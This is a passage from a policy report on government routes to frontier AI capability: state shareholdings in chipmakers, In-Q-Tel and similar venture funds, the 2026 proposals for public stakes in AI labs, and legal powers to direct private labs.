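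Abu Dhabi's state investment company, Mubadala, owns most of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips because the cost was too high. Abu Dhabi's own AI institutes still depend on American accelerators and on the US government's permission to import them.

China has gone furthest towards linking shareholdings to AI computing. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $95 billion in all. It has bought shares in dozens of companies, including SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and in 2025 officials told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A Chinese state laboratory can train a model on accelerators made by a company that the state partly owns. This depends on the state's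 control over who may buy foreign chips and which chips its data centres must use, as well as on its shareholdings.

China's weak point is production. American export controls keep ASML's best machines out of the country, so SMIC makes chips more slowly and throws more of them away. In June 2025 a senior US export official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts gave much higher estimates, but all of them were well below Nvidia's output, which was in the millions.

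Japan is trying to build a leading chipmaker almost from nothing. Rapidus, which eight large companies founded in 2022, plans to start mass production of very advanced chips in 2027. By 2025 the government had promised it about 1.7 trillion yen ($11 billion) in support and planned to add more than 1 trillion yen. In early 2026 the government also bought 100 billion yen of shares and received a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions. Preferred Networks, one of the companies in Japan's trillion-weight model project, wants Rapidus to make an AI chip it designed. If both the factory and the chip work, Japan could have a domestic supply of chips for its own model. Rapidus has made test chips but has not yet shown that it can produce them cheaply in large numbers.

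| Government | Holding | Does the firm make leading AI accelerators? | Main source of the state's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel, about 5.8% in June 2026 | No | Nvidia, AMD and Intel |
| Taiwan | TSMC, about 6% | Yes, for Nvidia and others | Nvidia |
| Abu Dhabi | GlobalFoundries, a majority | No | American suppliers |
| China | SMIC and many others | It makes Huawei's, which are weaker | Huawei and other Chinese firms |
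| Japan | Rapidus, with a golden share | Not yet | Nvidia |

### Taxpayers' returns and secure supply

Supporters of the Intel stake say that taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they subsidise. If Intel recovered, a grant would have paid back nothing beyond the limited profit-sharing terms, whereas the shares had almost tripled in value by December 2026. This gain also counts against an early criticism by a senator, who in a September 2025 letter called Intel "a failing company" and objected that the president had given it billions "with no meaningful strings attached" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

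The objection about conditions is still a good one. In April 2026 Intel spent $14.2 billion to buy back the 49% of an Irish factory that it had sold to the investment firm Apollo. The purchase may have been sensible, but it added no factories in the United States. A good return on one stake is also weak evidence about the next. The government lost about $10 billion on its shares in General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, as OPB notes, although it made more than $20 billion on the insurer AIG.

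The case for secure supply is more relevant to AI. Nearly all leading accelerators come from Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade or attack could stop the supply. Intel is the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors, so the United States has good reason to keep it in business. The warrants help by making it expensive for Intel to sell its factories. But grants had the same purpose, and TSMC has made Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona since late 2025 without the US government owning any of TSMC. An order for AI chips would help Intel's factories more than buying more shares would, because they need outside customers most.

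### Pressure, favouritism and the law

The main evidence of political pressure comes from lawsuit documents that WIRED obtained and Stan (2026) summarises in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. In early August 2025 Trump called on Tan to resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him on 11 August. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said this would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the directors did not find the terms attractive. They approved the deal two days later.

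Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the directors and the department on the company's behalf in March 2026. His suit (Paisner, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*) began in a Delaware state court and is now before a federal court, where a hearing is due on 10 December. He says the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. According to Calcalist, Lutnick said in a video soon after the deal that Tan had told him beforehand that he did not want the grants at all. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' suggestion that Intel wanted the grants paid early.

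The notes of Shapiro's call seem too specific to dismiss, and Intel had little reason to invent them at the time. They don't show whether the directors acted wrongly, since a board that expects the government to punish a refusal may serve its shareholders by accepting. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told Deccan Herald that chip companies no longer know when officials might press them to change their plans. That uncertainty matters because a chip factory takes years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars.

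Favouritism is harder to demonstrate. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether the government's stake might lead companies seeking the president's favour to order more chips from Intel, and Shapiro advised Intel to consider how the administration's support might help with customers. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a few weeks after the deal. But that stake was worth about $12 billion in November 2026, so politics need not explain the purchase, and the foundry earns very little from outside customers, which suggests that few companies have rushed to place orders. The government still has a conflict of interest, because it sets tariffs, grants export licences and buys computers, and it now profits when Intel does better than its rivals.

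The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is uncertain. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, and lets the Commerce Department enter into "other transactions", but it does not mention buying shares. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorised. It also warned that foreign governments might treat it differently because the US government is now a shareholder. This is a serious matter because Intel made 76% of its sales outside the United States in 2024.

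Defenders of the deal can reply that Intel agreed to it and that few people have the right to challenge it in court. Those facts may protect the existing shares, but they are a weak basis for buying more. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly authorising such stakes. It could also attach a right to buy a certain amount of a company's output when supplies run short, which is the condition that matters most for a government AI programme.

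## In-Q-Tel and other government venture funds

Government venture funds buy stakes in young companies and can pay them to adapt products to what officials need. These stakes are much smaller than the US government's stake in Intel, which gives the government no claim on Intel's chips. The best-known fund is In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up in 1999. It has brought useful software into the intelligence agencies, but it has no publicly known stake in a developer of frontier models.

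### From an agency's need to a product in use

By the late 1990s, private companies were ahead of the CIA in information technology, and many start-ups avoided government work because the purchasing rules were slow and expensive. Yannuzzi (2000), in *In-Q-Tel*, gives an insider's account of how the agency responded. At the CIA's request, Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel as an independent non-profit corporation in February 1999. The CIA gave it a first contract in March. A five-year charter set out the relationship, and a contract renewable each year provided the funding. In-Q-Tel could make deals without the CIA's approval. At first it did only unclassified work, on products that companies could also sell to other customers.

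*The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) lists eight steps from identifying a need to putting a product into use. A CIA office with 13 staff asked people across the agency what they needed, ranked the answers and removed anything secret. In-Q-Tel then looked for companies with suitable technology and signed contracts with the best ones. Each company demonstrated its product, built a prototype and tested it. The CIA office and In-Q-Tel ran a first trial, and the intended users ran another. If the product worked, the CIA bought it under a separate contract. This step was often the slowest, because as many as six review boards had to approve new software or hardware.

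In many deals, In-Q-Tel pays for a work programme, an agreed set of changes to the company's product. In-Q-Tel's *$1.5 Million Contract Funds Product Development and Investment in Convera* (2003) describes one such deal, in which the search-software firm Convera received $1,532,500 to develop tools for the intelligence agencies over six months. Under the original charter, In-Q-Tel and its partner companies owned whatever they invented, and the government got a permanent, free licence to use those inventions for its own purposes.

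In-Q-Tel usually invests alongside private funds. According to slides from In-Q-Tel (2024), it invests $250,000 to $500,000 when it only buys shares, and up to $3 million when the investment includes a work programme. It does not take control of companies, but it may send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and it has information rights, which let it see company reports that outsiders can't. According to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025), private investors typically put in about $40 for every dollar from In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel's small share of the money, about 2.4%, helps to explain why it has so little formal power.

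In-Q-Tel does not pay its profits to shareholders. Under an early agreement that Molzahn describes, half of the profits from CIA money went back into In-Q-Tel's work on the agency's problems and half went to technology projects that the CIA chose.

### Deals and finances

In-Q-Tel examines about 1,000 companies a year. According to Sherwood News' *These are the AI companies that the CIA is investing in*, its head of investments, George Hoyem, said in 2020 that it made 50 to 60 investments a year, mostly of $1 million to $4 million. He said 70% of these investments led to a trial and that agencies adopted about half. German counts more than 800 companies that In-Q-Tel has invested in since 1999 and estimates the total investment at $1.8 billion or more.

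The table's figures, in millions of dollars, come from tax filings published in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* and, for the latest year, Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*.

| Year to March | Grants | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 56 | 58 | 46 | 100 |
| 2021 | 116 | 324 | 107 | 879 |
| 2023 | 124 | 184 | 118 | 931 |
| 2024 | 103 | 108 | 142 | 895 |
| 2025 | 114 | 132 | 134 | 880 |

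The CIA hoped that In-Q-Tel would gradually need less public money. The firm has become much richer, but Sherwood News calculates that it would have lost money in 12 of 13 years without government grants.

In-Q-Tel's net assets of $880 million would cover Anthropic's operating costs for less than five days at the level of the third quarter of 2026. In-Q-Tel could not spend all of that quickly, because more than half of its assets are investments made for its mission, mostly in start-ups. The total amount that German estimates In-Q-Tel has invested since 1999 would cover about nine days.

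### Keyhole

Keyhole, a small company in California, made software that let users fly over a three-dimensional map of the Earth built from satellite and aerial photographs. It already had customers in television, property and insurance. In-Q-Tel invested in February 2003 on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which had begun funding In-Q-Tel the year before. An official at the agency said that the agency had the software working inside the Pentagon within two weeks (In-Q-Tel, 2003). The agency used it to support American troops in Iraq (In-Q-Tel, 2003; Route Fifty, *In-Q-Tel investment proves its worth in Iraq*, 2003). In-Q-Tel paid for changes to make the software work better with government map data.

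The agency got the software so quickly because Keyhole had already built it. But the government had no way to keep the company independent. Google bought it in October 2004 and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares and sold more than 5,000 of them for about $2.2 million, according to Ingram. That was a good return on a small investment, but the mapping agency's benefit was early use of the software.

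### Palantir

Palantir needed In-Q-Tel much more than Keyhole did. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, thought that software like PayPal's fraud detection could help find terrorists. Briefly's *From CIA cash to local police* recounts that venture capital firms turned Palantir down in 2004, but a partner at one of them suggested In-Q-Tel. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* reports that in 2005 Palantir still had no customers and no investor except Thiel. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million.

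Access to the CIA's analysts was probably worth more to Palantir than the money. The company's engineers worked beside the analysts and repeatedly revised its first product, Gotham, according to SuperSummary's summary of a 2025 book about the company. Gotham combines scattered records so that an analyst can see how people, places and events are connected. Forbes reported in 2013 that the CIA was Palantir's only customer for about three years. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan later used the software to avoid ambushes and roadside bombs, according to Built In's *Inside Palantir*.

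The CIA and the military each got a tool designed around their analysts' work, but neither got ownership of the software. The government's licence covered inventions made under the agreement with In-Q-Tel, not Palantir's whole product, and the Pentagon now rents the Maven Smart System from the company. In-Q-Tel has sold its Palantir shares but has not published its profit on them. Its programme income jumped to $202 million in the year to March 2021, the year Palantir's shares began trading, so some of that income may have come from Palantir.

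This success is discouraging for a government that wants its own models. The CIA helped a start-up survive and build what the agency needed, and twenty years later the government depends on that company.

### AI investments and Snow Globe

AI companies made up the largest part of the portfolio In-Q-Tel lists publicly when Sherwood News studied it in 2024. Sixteen of them, about 28%, sold tools for hosting or running models. Eight others analysed satellite images and similar data. Another, Behavioral Signals, sold software that tries to detect emotion and stress in voices.

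None of the companies that Sherwood News named was a frontier developer. The closest was Databricks, a data company that In-Q-Tel backed in 2016. Databricks released DBRX, one of the best open-weight models at the time, in March 2024, but better ones soon followed. In-Q-Tel keeps some investments secret, so it could have an undisclosed stake in a leading lab. There would be little point in such a stake, because OpenAI and Google already sell to the Pentagon without In-Q-Tel introducing them, and $3 million would pay for only about half of the chip time that DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

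In-Q-Tel's more recent AI investments are also in specialised products. PipeSeed, a directory of investors, lists it among the backers of a $143 million funding round in January 2026 for Deepgram, which makes speech-recognition models. In-Q-Tel has also invested in Twenty, a start-up that uses AI agents for offensive hacking and, according to Forbes, won a contract with US Cyber Command in 2025.

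In May 2026 In-Q-Tel said it would make fewer, larger investments. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* lists the main areas as autonomous machines, critical infrastructure and getting supplies to troops under attack. The chief executive, Steve Bowsher, wants the government to buy large numbers of cheap unmanned machines and deploy new technology faster. About a dozen staff lost their jobs or left, leaving about 180. The new strategy favours AI that runs on drones or in remote places, and none of the three areas requires a large general-purpose model.

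In-Q-Tel also builds some software itself. Its laboratory, IQT Labs, made Snow Globe, a program that uses language models to play war games in which players describe their moves in ordinary words. Two of the lab's researchers, Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennan, published the code in 2024. One model acts as the referee and others play characters, such as a head of government or a military adviser. The referee describes a situation, the players write what they would do, and the referee describes the consequences and starts the next round. People can take any of these roles. Games with only AI players cost little to run, so researchers can repeat them many times and compare the outcomes.

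*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the CIA in which people played with and against AI characters to study how analysts and AI might work together. Snow Globe runs on language models that others trained, so the project gives the CIA useful practical experience of using such models but no experience of building one.

### What a venture fund can and cannot do

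The most dependable benefit is early knowledge. In-Q-Tel writes reports for the agencies even on companies it doesn't back, and Bowsher says a CIA science director valued In-Q-Tel because it meant "no surprises". In AI, officials could learn from such reports about a new chip design or a cheaper training method before it became widely known.

A fund can also get future users to adapt and test products. German gives the example of Altaeros, whose self-flying balloon for carrying communications equipment tore apart in a demonstration for a government agency. The agency suggested stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked. In-Q-Tel also helps many companies find their first government customer. Hoyem said in 2020 that 95% of the companies it had backed had never worked for the federal government.

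A state-run lab could use a government venture fund to find suppliers of testing tools, security software or specialised chips. But the fund doesn't have the staff or money to train a frontier model, and its stakes are too small to stop a company from being sold or refusing government work.

### The Pentagon, Britain and NATO

Other public funds have copied parts of In-Q-Tel's approach or added much more money. The last column shows how long each full sum would fund the $40-billion-a-year lab.

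| Fund | Money | What it mainly offers | Time at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel | $880 million in net assets | Small stakes and work programmes | 8 days |
| Office of Strategic Capital (Pentagon) | Up to $100 billion in lending | Loans and loan guarantees | 2.5 years |
| National Security Strategic Investment Fund (Britain) | £85 million at its launch in 2018 | Stakes in start-ups and venture funds | 1 day |
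| Sovereign AI Unit (Britain) | Up to £500 million | Investment in British AI, and computing time | 6 days |
| NATO Innovation Fund | Over €1 billion from 24 countries | Stakes in start-ups and venture funds | 11 days |

Only the Office of Strategic Capital works on the scale of a frontier lab. In 2025, Congress allowed it to lend up to $100 billion, mainly for critical minerals and related industries, and its first direct loan was $150 million to the rare-earths company MP Materials. Borrowers own what they build, so a loan for a data centre would not by itself give the Pentagon a computer or a model.

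Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund most closely resembles In-Q-Tel. It invests beside private funds in technology with both civilian and security uses, such as quantum computing. The Sovereign AI Unit is the only fund in the table with AI as its main purpose. Its budget could help a promising company or pay for a modest model, and is far more than the roughly $50 million a year that a government needs to adapt and run an open-weight model. The NATO fund, which the United States has not joined, has backed Fractile, a British start-up designing chips for running AI models. If Fractile succeeds, its chips could make models cheaper to run.

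### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and results

According to Szoldra's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*, the Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had financial connections to companies it had funded. In-Q-Tel's conflict-of-interest policy requires trustees and staff to disclose such connections and stay out of related decisions, but trustees without a conflict can vote to waive the rule for a colleague. The latest tax filing lists a transaction of $593,748 involving a current trustee, the venture investor Ted Schlein. That does not show wrongdoing. A fund that wants experienced investors as trustees will have some of these connections, though the waiver is harder to defend than the connections themselves.

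The Intercept (2022) reported that In-Q-Tel's chief executive and its president had set up Chain Bridge I, a private investment company that planned to raise $200 million and buy a business likely to profit from defence spending. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, called this "the revolving door on steroids". In-Q-Tel replied that its board had approved the venture in advance as an outside activity, with conditions to keep it separate from In-Q-Tel. Even so, the two executives learned in their main jobs what the agencies wanted to buy, and it would be difficult to keep that knowledge from influencing a private investment.

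The pay of In-Q-Tel's executives has also drawn criticism. Bowsher received almost $4 million in the year to March 2025. Sue Gordon, a former CIA officer who helped to start In-Q-Tel, answered an earlier complaint about pay by pointing out that the head of the defence company Northrop Grumman earns far more. But Northrop Grumman is a much larger company and, unlike In-Q-Tel, has to make a profit.

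The secrecy makes it hard to tell who makes In-Q-Tel's decisions. Its charter gave it the freedom to choose investments, but according to the Journal article, which SOFREP republished, it consults the CIA on almost all of them. Both can be true if the CIA advises but has no formal veto. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of purchases could reveal how spies work, and In-Q-Tel discloses more about its finances in its tax filings than the CIA does about its own. The filings do not show which investments failed or how much each one cost.

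Whether In-Q-Tel achieves much is the hardest question to settle. An outside review in 2001 found that its model made sense (Nextgov, *In-Q-Tel still proving its worth*, 2001) but criticised its lack of performance measures (Government Executive, *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up*, 2001). The CIA then set aside money for trials so that offices would not have to pay for them from their own budgets. In-Q-Tel now judges itself by how many products agencies test and adopt.

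Hoyem's adoption figures are encouraging, but they come from In-Q-Tel, and a product counts as adopted whether one office uses it or the whole agency does. The figures also do not show what would have happened without In-Q-Tel. Palantir might well have failed, while Keyhole already had paying customers and might have reached the Pentagon anyway. A better test would compare the companies In-Q-Tel backed with similar ones it turned down, but outsiders cannot do this because In-Q-Tel does not publish its rejections.

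## Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In-Q-Tel buys stakes in small suppliers, but in 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. The proposals range from a voluntary gift of a 5% stake to a compulsory transfer of 50%. All three are mainly meant to share wealth, and only Sanders's would give the government much say in what the companies build.

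### The plans of April to July 2026

OpenAI published its version first, in an April policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to start the fund.

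Trump confirmed the discussions on 5 June. He told reporters about "concepts" in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", but gave no figures. He also said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Later that month, he said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to give 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The same share of Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion.

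It is unclear whether Anthropic took part in the talks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) recounts a report from a month earlier by the news site NOTUS that the administration was talking to several leading AI companies besides OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and they don't necessarily conflict, since NOTUS may not have meant Anthropic.

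In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, humanity should benefit from the wealth it creates. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

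The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful. The government would also get equal representation on each company's board, according to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion in the summer of 2026, so most of the fund would have to be stakes in other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund and its payments to the public would still shrink if the companies lost value.

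### What has happened since July

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. No AI company is publicly known to have transferred shares to the government since then. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it, which is very unlikely while Republicans control them. If it did pass, the Research Service says, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

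Even a voluntary gift of shares would probably require legislation. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes public stakes, says in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that Congress would have to set up the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds. Trump ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, but it has made little progress, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* by Schena (2026), who studies such funds. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion in which the administration has instead invested in companies, including Intel. The income from these deals goes to the government with no set purpose.

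In a June survey cited by Schena, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Once its shares are trading, the US government could buy some on the open market without the company's agreement. It might become harder for Anthropic to give the government shares, because outside shareholders could sue, as one did over the Intel deal. Anthropic would have some defence because the directors of a public benefit corporation, which it is, may weigh a public mission against profit.

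### What a 5% stake is worth and what it can decide

A share can carry a claim on profits, a vote, or both. The owner can make money by receiving dividends or by selling the share for more than it cost. Shareholders with votes elect directors and decide on large transactions such as mergers.

If an AI company worth $1 trillion gave the government 5% of its shares, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. The last column of the table is based on a fund paying out 5% of its value each year, as in Sanders's bill.

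| Public holding | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $146 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic, at mid-2026 valuations | $91 billion | $266 | $13 |
| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise much of the money for the public's dividends. If Sanders's fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% holding would fall to about 30% after ten years, and the public's voting power would fall with it.

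The votes that come with a public stake may carry little influence. Anthropic's filing sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to keep the company to its mission, elects a majority of the directors. Through a company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. That share also lets them choose the other three directors (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic上市在即*).

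If every other share carries one vote, a government that owned 5% of Anthropic would have about 2.5% of the general vote and could not elect any directors. With 50% of the ordinary shares, it would have about 25% of the vote, and the founders could still outvote it. The founders' voting power would depend little on how much of the company they own. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

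The founders could lose this power, because their 50.1% ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. But the trust would still choose most of the board.

Sanders's bill seems designed to get around arrangements like this. Companies would have to hand over shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding, which suggests the fund would receive half of each class, including those with extra votes. The summary does not explain how this would work for a class with only one share.

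A 5% public stake would give just as little control over other leading developers, because a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and Google's two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company.

A golden share gives a government a veto but no profits. U.S. Steel granted one to the U.S. government in 2025 to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and the government can use it to stop the company from closing plants. In China, state bodies bought 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in 2021 and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. These rights give a government more control than a larger stake in ordinary shares would.

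None of the published American plans would give the government a model's weights or reserved compute, though Sanders's commissioners might be able to use their votes to get them. A 5% stake would help a state-run lab mainly by providing money. If Congress agreed to spend it that way, $50 billion would fund the $40-billion-a-year frontier lab for 15 months.

### Foreign states that already own shares

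Several governments already own parts of American AI labs through their investment funds. In February 2026, GIC, one of Singapore's two big state investors, announced that it and the investment firm Coatue had led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the next round, in May (GIC, 2026). Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, and MGX, an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, also took part in the May round.

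| Fund | Government | Labs it has invested in | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Not published |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Not published |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Not published |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | About $500 million in 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Not published |

Mubadala's shares in Anthropic came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and reportedly carried no votes. The other funds' rights are mostly secret. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the company's listing, investors with voting preferred shares together elected one of its seven directors. They chose Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. A separate agreement on investors' rights is not public, so some funds may receive information that outsiders don't.

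Singapore's shares in Anthropic, whatever rights they carry, did not protect its access to Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic shut off the model for everyone after Washington restricted foreigners' access. Singapore's GIC had helped to lead the company's funding round weeks earlier. The shares can make Singapore richer if Anthropic does well, but it still relies on SEA-LION for a model it can run on its own terms.

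The Congressional Research Service says that Chinese state investments in AI companies often come with certain decision-making rights. It also cites a study that found that, among Chinese AI firms that had received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first.

### When the regulator is also an owner

The US government decides who may use new American models and buys them for its own staff. If it also owned shares in the companies, its decisions would affect the value of its investments. In June 2026, it restricted Anthropic's model. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic at the time, each 1% that the restriction added to OpenAI's value would have raised the value of the government's stake by about $426 million. Officials might have acted purely for security reasons, but Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt it.

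If every leading company gave the government the same share, as Altman proposes, the government would have much less reason to favour one over another. But it would profit when those companies all did well at the expense of newcomers, open-weight developers or customers. The American Action Forum warns that a government with seats on rival boards would have reason to manage the whole industry and discourage competition. US antitrust law already forbids the same person from being a director of two competing companies. The Forum also expects companies to lobby the government for rules that keep others out, and customers to choose AI tools for political reasons.

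Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the simpler point that a stake would give the government a reason to want these companies to grow. The federal government already has such a reason, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% shareholding would add a claim on about another 4% of pre-tax profits, since shareholders own only what is left after tax. However, tax revenue comes in slowly from the whole economy, while everyone can see how a share price moves on the day of a government announcement.

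Supporters have two main answers. The first is non-voting shares, which would keep officials out of the boardroom and largely remove the Forum's worry about rival boards. But the government would still have a financial interest in its own decisions. The second is an independent fund with fixed rules, such as Norway's, which may not own more than 10% of a listed company. Alaska's fund has invested the state's oil money since 1976 and pays residents a yearly dividend, which will be $1,200 in 2026.

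Sanders's commission is a less convincing example of independence. It would be expected to use its votes to change what companies do, and the president might be able to remove its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two independent boards while they challenged their removal. Schena thinks a national fund could work, but would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, which he says are scarce in Washington.

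In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, defend public stakes on democratic grounds. They think critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such deals. Their argument supports voting rights as well as money, so it fits Sanders's plan much better than a gift of a 5% stake without voting rights.

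### Full public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should take over AI companies entirely. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few rich owners should not control it. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, so the owners "should get nothing". He added this point after readers mistook an earlier version for a call to bail the companies out. Some of them were thinking of the large sums France paid when it nationalised industries in the 1980s.

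Ackerman's evidence is mostly about whether the public can trust AI companies. He cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. He also quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman suspects that such forecasts may be hype to raise the companies' share prices, but he thinks the public should not have to guess whether they are. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect the labs but a weaker one for taking them over, because a government could get inspection rights without owning anything.

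Of these proposals, only full ownership would give the state a working lab and the weights of a frontier model. Taking a lab without compensation would also be the surest way to lose its staff. They receive much of their pay in shares, so confiscation would wipe out their savings along with the founders' fortunes. Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the means of taking ownership. The Trump administration has used that law to acquire stakes in companies, according to the American Action Forum, but the law gives the government no power to seize shares from unwilling owners.

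Other critics think public ownership would fail even if it were legal. Nighohossian argues in the Washington Examiner that an AI company owned by the government would face the same political interference as one built by the government. For example, a new administration could change which newspapers a model treats as reliable. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's bill to drive companies abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by also taxing companies that move but keep their managers or most of their shareholders in the United States, but it could not stop a researcher from founding a new company in London or Toronto.

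Taiwan's stake in TSMC shows that a government can be a part owner of a successful technology company. But Taiwan's government invested at the start, when the company needed its money, and let professional managers run it. Sanders and Ackerman would have the government take shares from people who already run successful companies, and it would need many of those people to stay.

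## Legal powers to direct or take over a private lab

The US government can influence a private lab without building its own or holding any shares. Its powers range from asking a lab what it is training to taking over the whole company. The more of these powers it can use, the less reason it has to build its own lab. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the government can demand | Main limit | Used on an AI lab? |
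|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Facts about models, tests and computers | No say over release | Yes, from 2023 to January 2025 |
| Early access | A look at a model before release | Voluntary on paper | Yes, by agreement |
| Export controls | That foreigners get no access | Cannot make a lab supply anyone | Yes, in June 2026 |
| Secrecy orders and classification | Silence about certain information | Do not cover most private research | No public case |
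| Defense Production Act (DPA) orders | First place in the queue, or a share of scarce supplies | May not cover a product the lab doesn't sell | Only threatened |
| Seizure | The company or its property | Needs a statute and full payment | No |

### Reporting and early access

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) created the first federal reporting duties for AI developers. It relied on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president survey companies about what they can produce. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and share the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

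*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the government again use section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), this time to survey labs every quarter. The survey would include models the labs use only internally, because officials may not otherwise know how far AI has advanced. The paper also proposes using section 708, which protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. Labs could use such an agreement to decide when they would all hold back a dangerous model.

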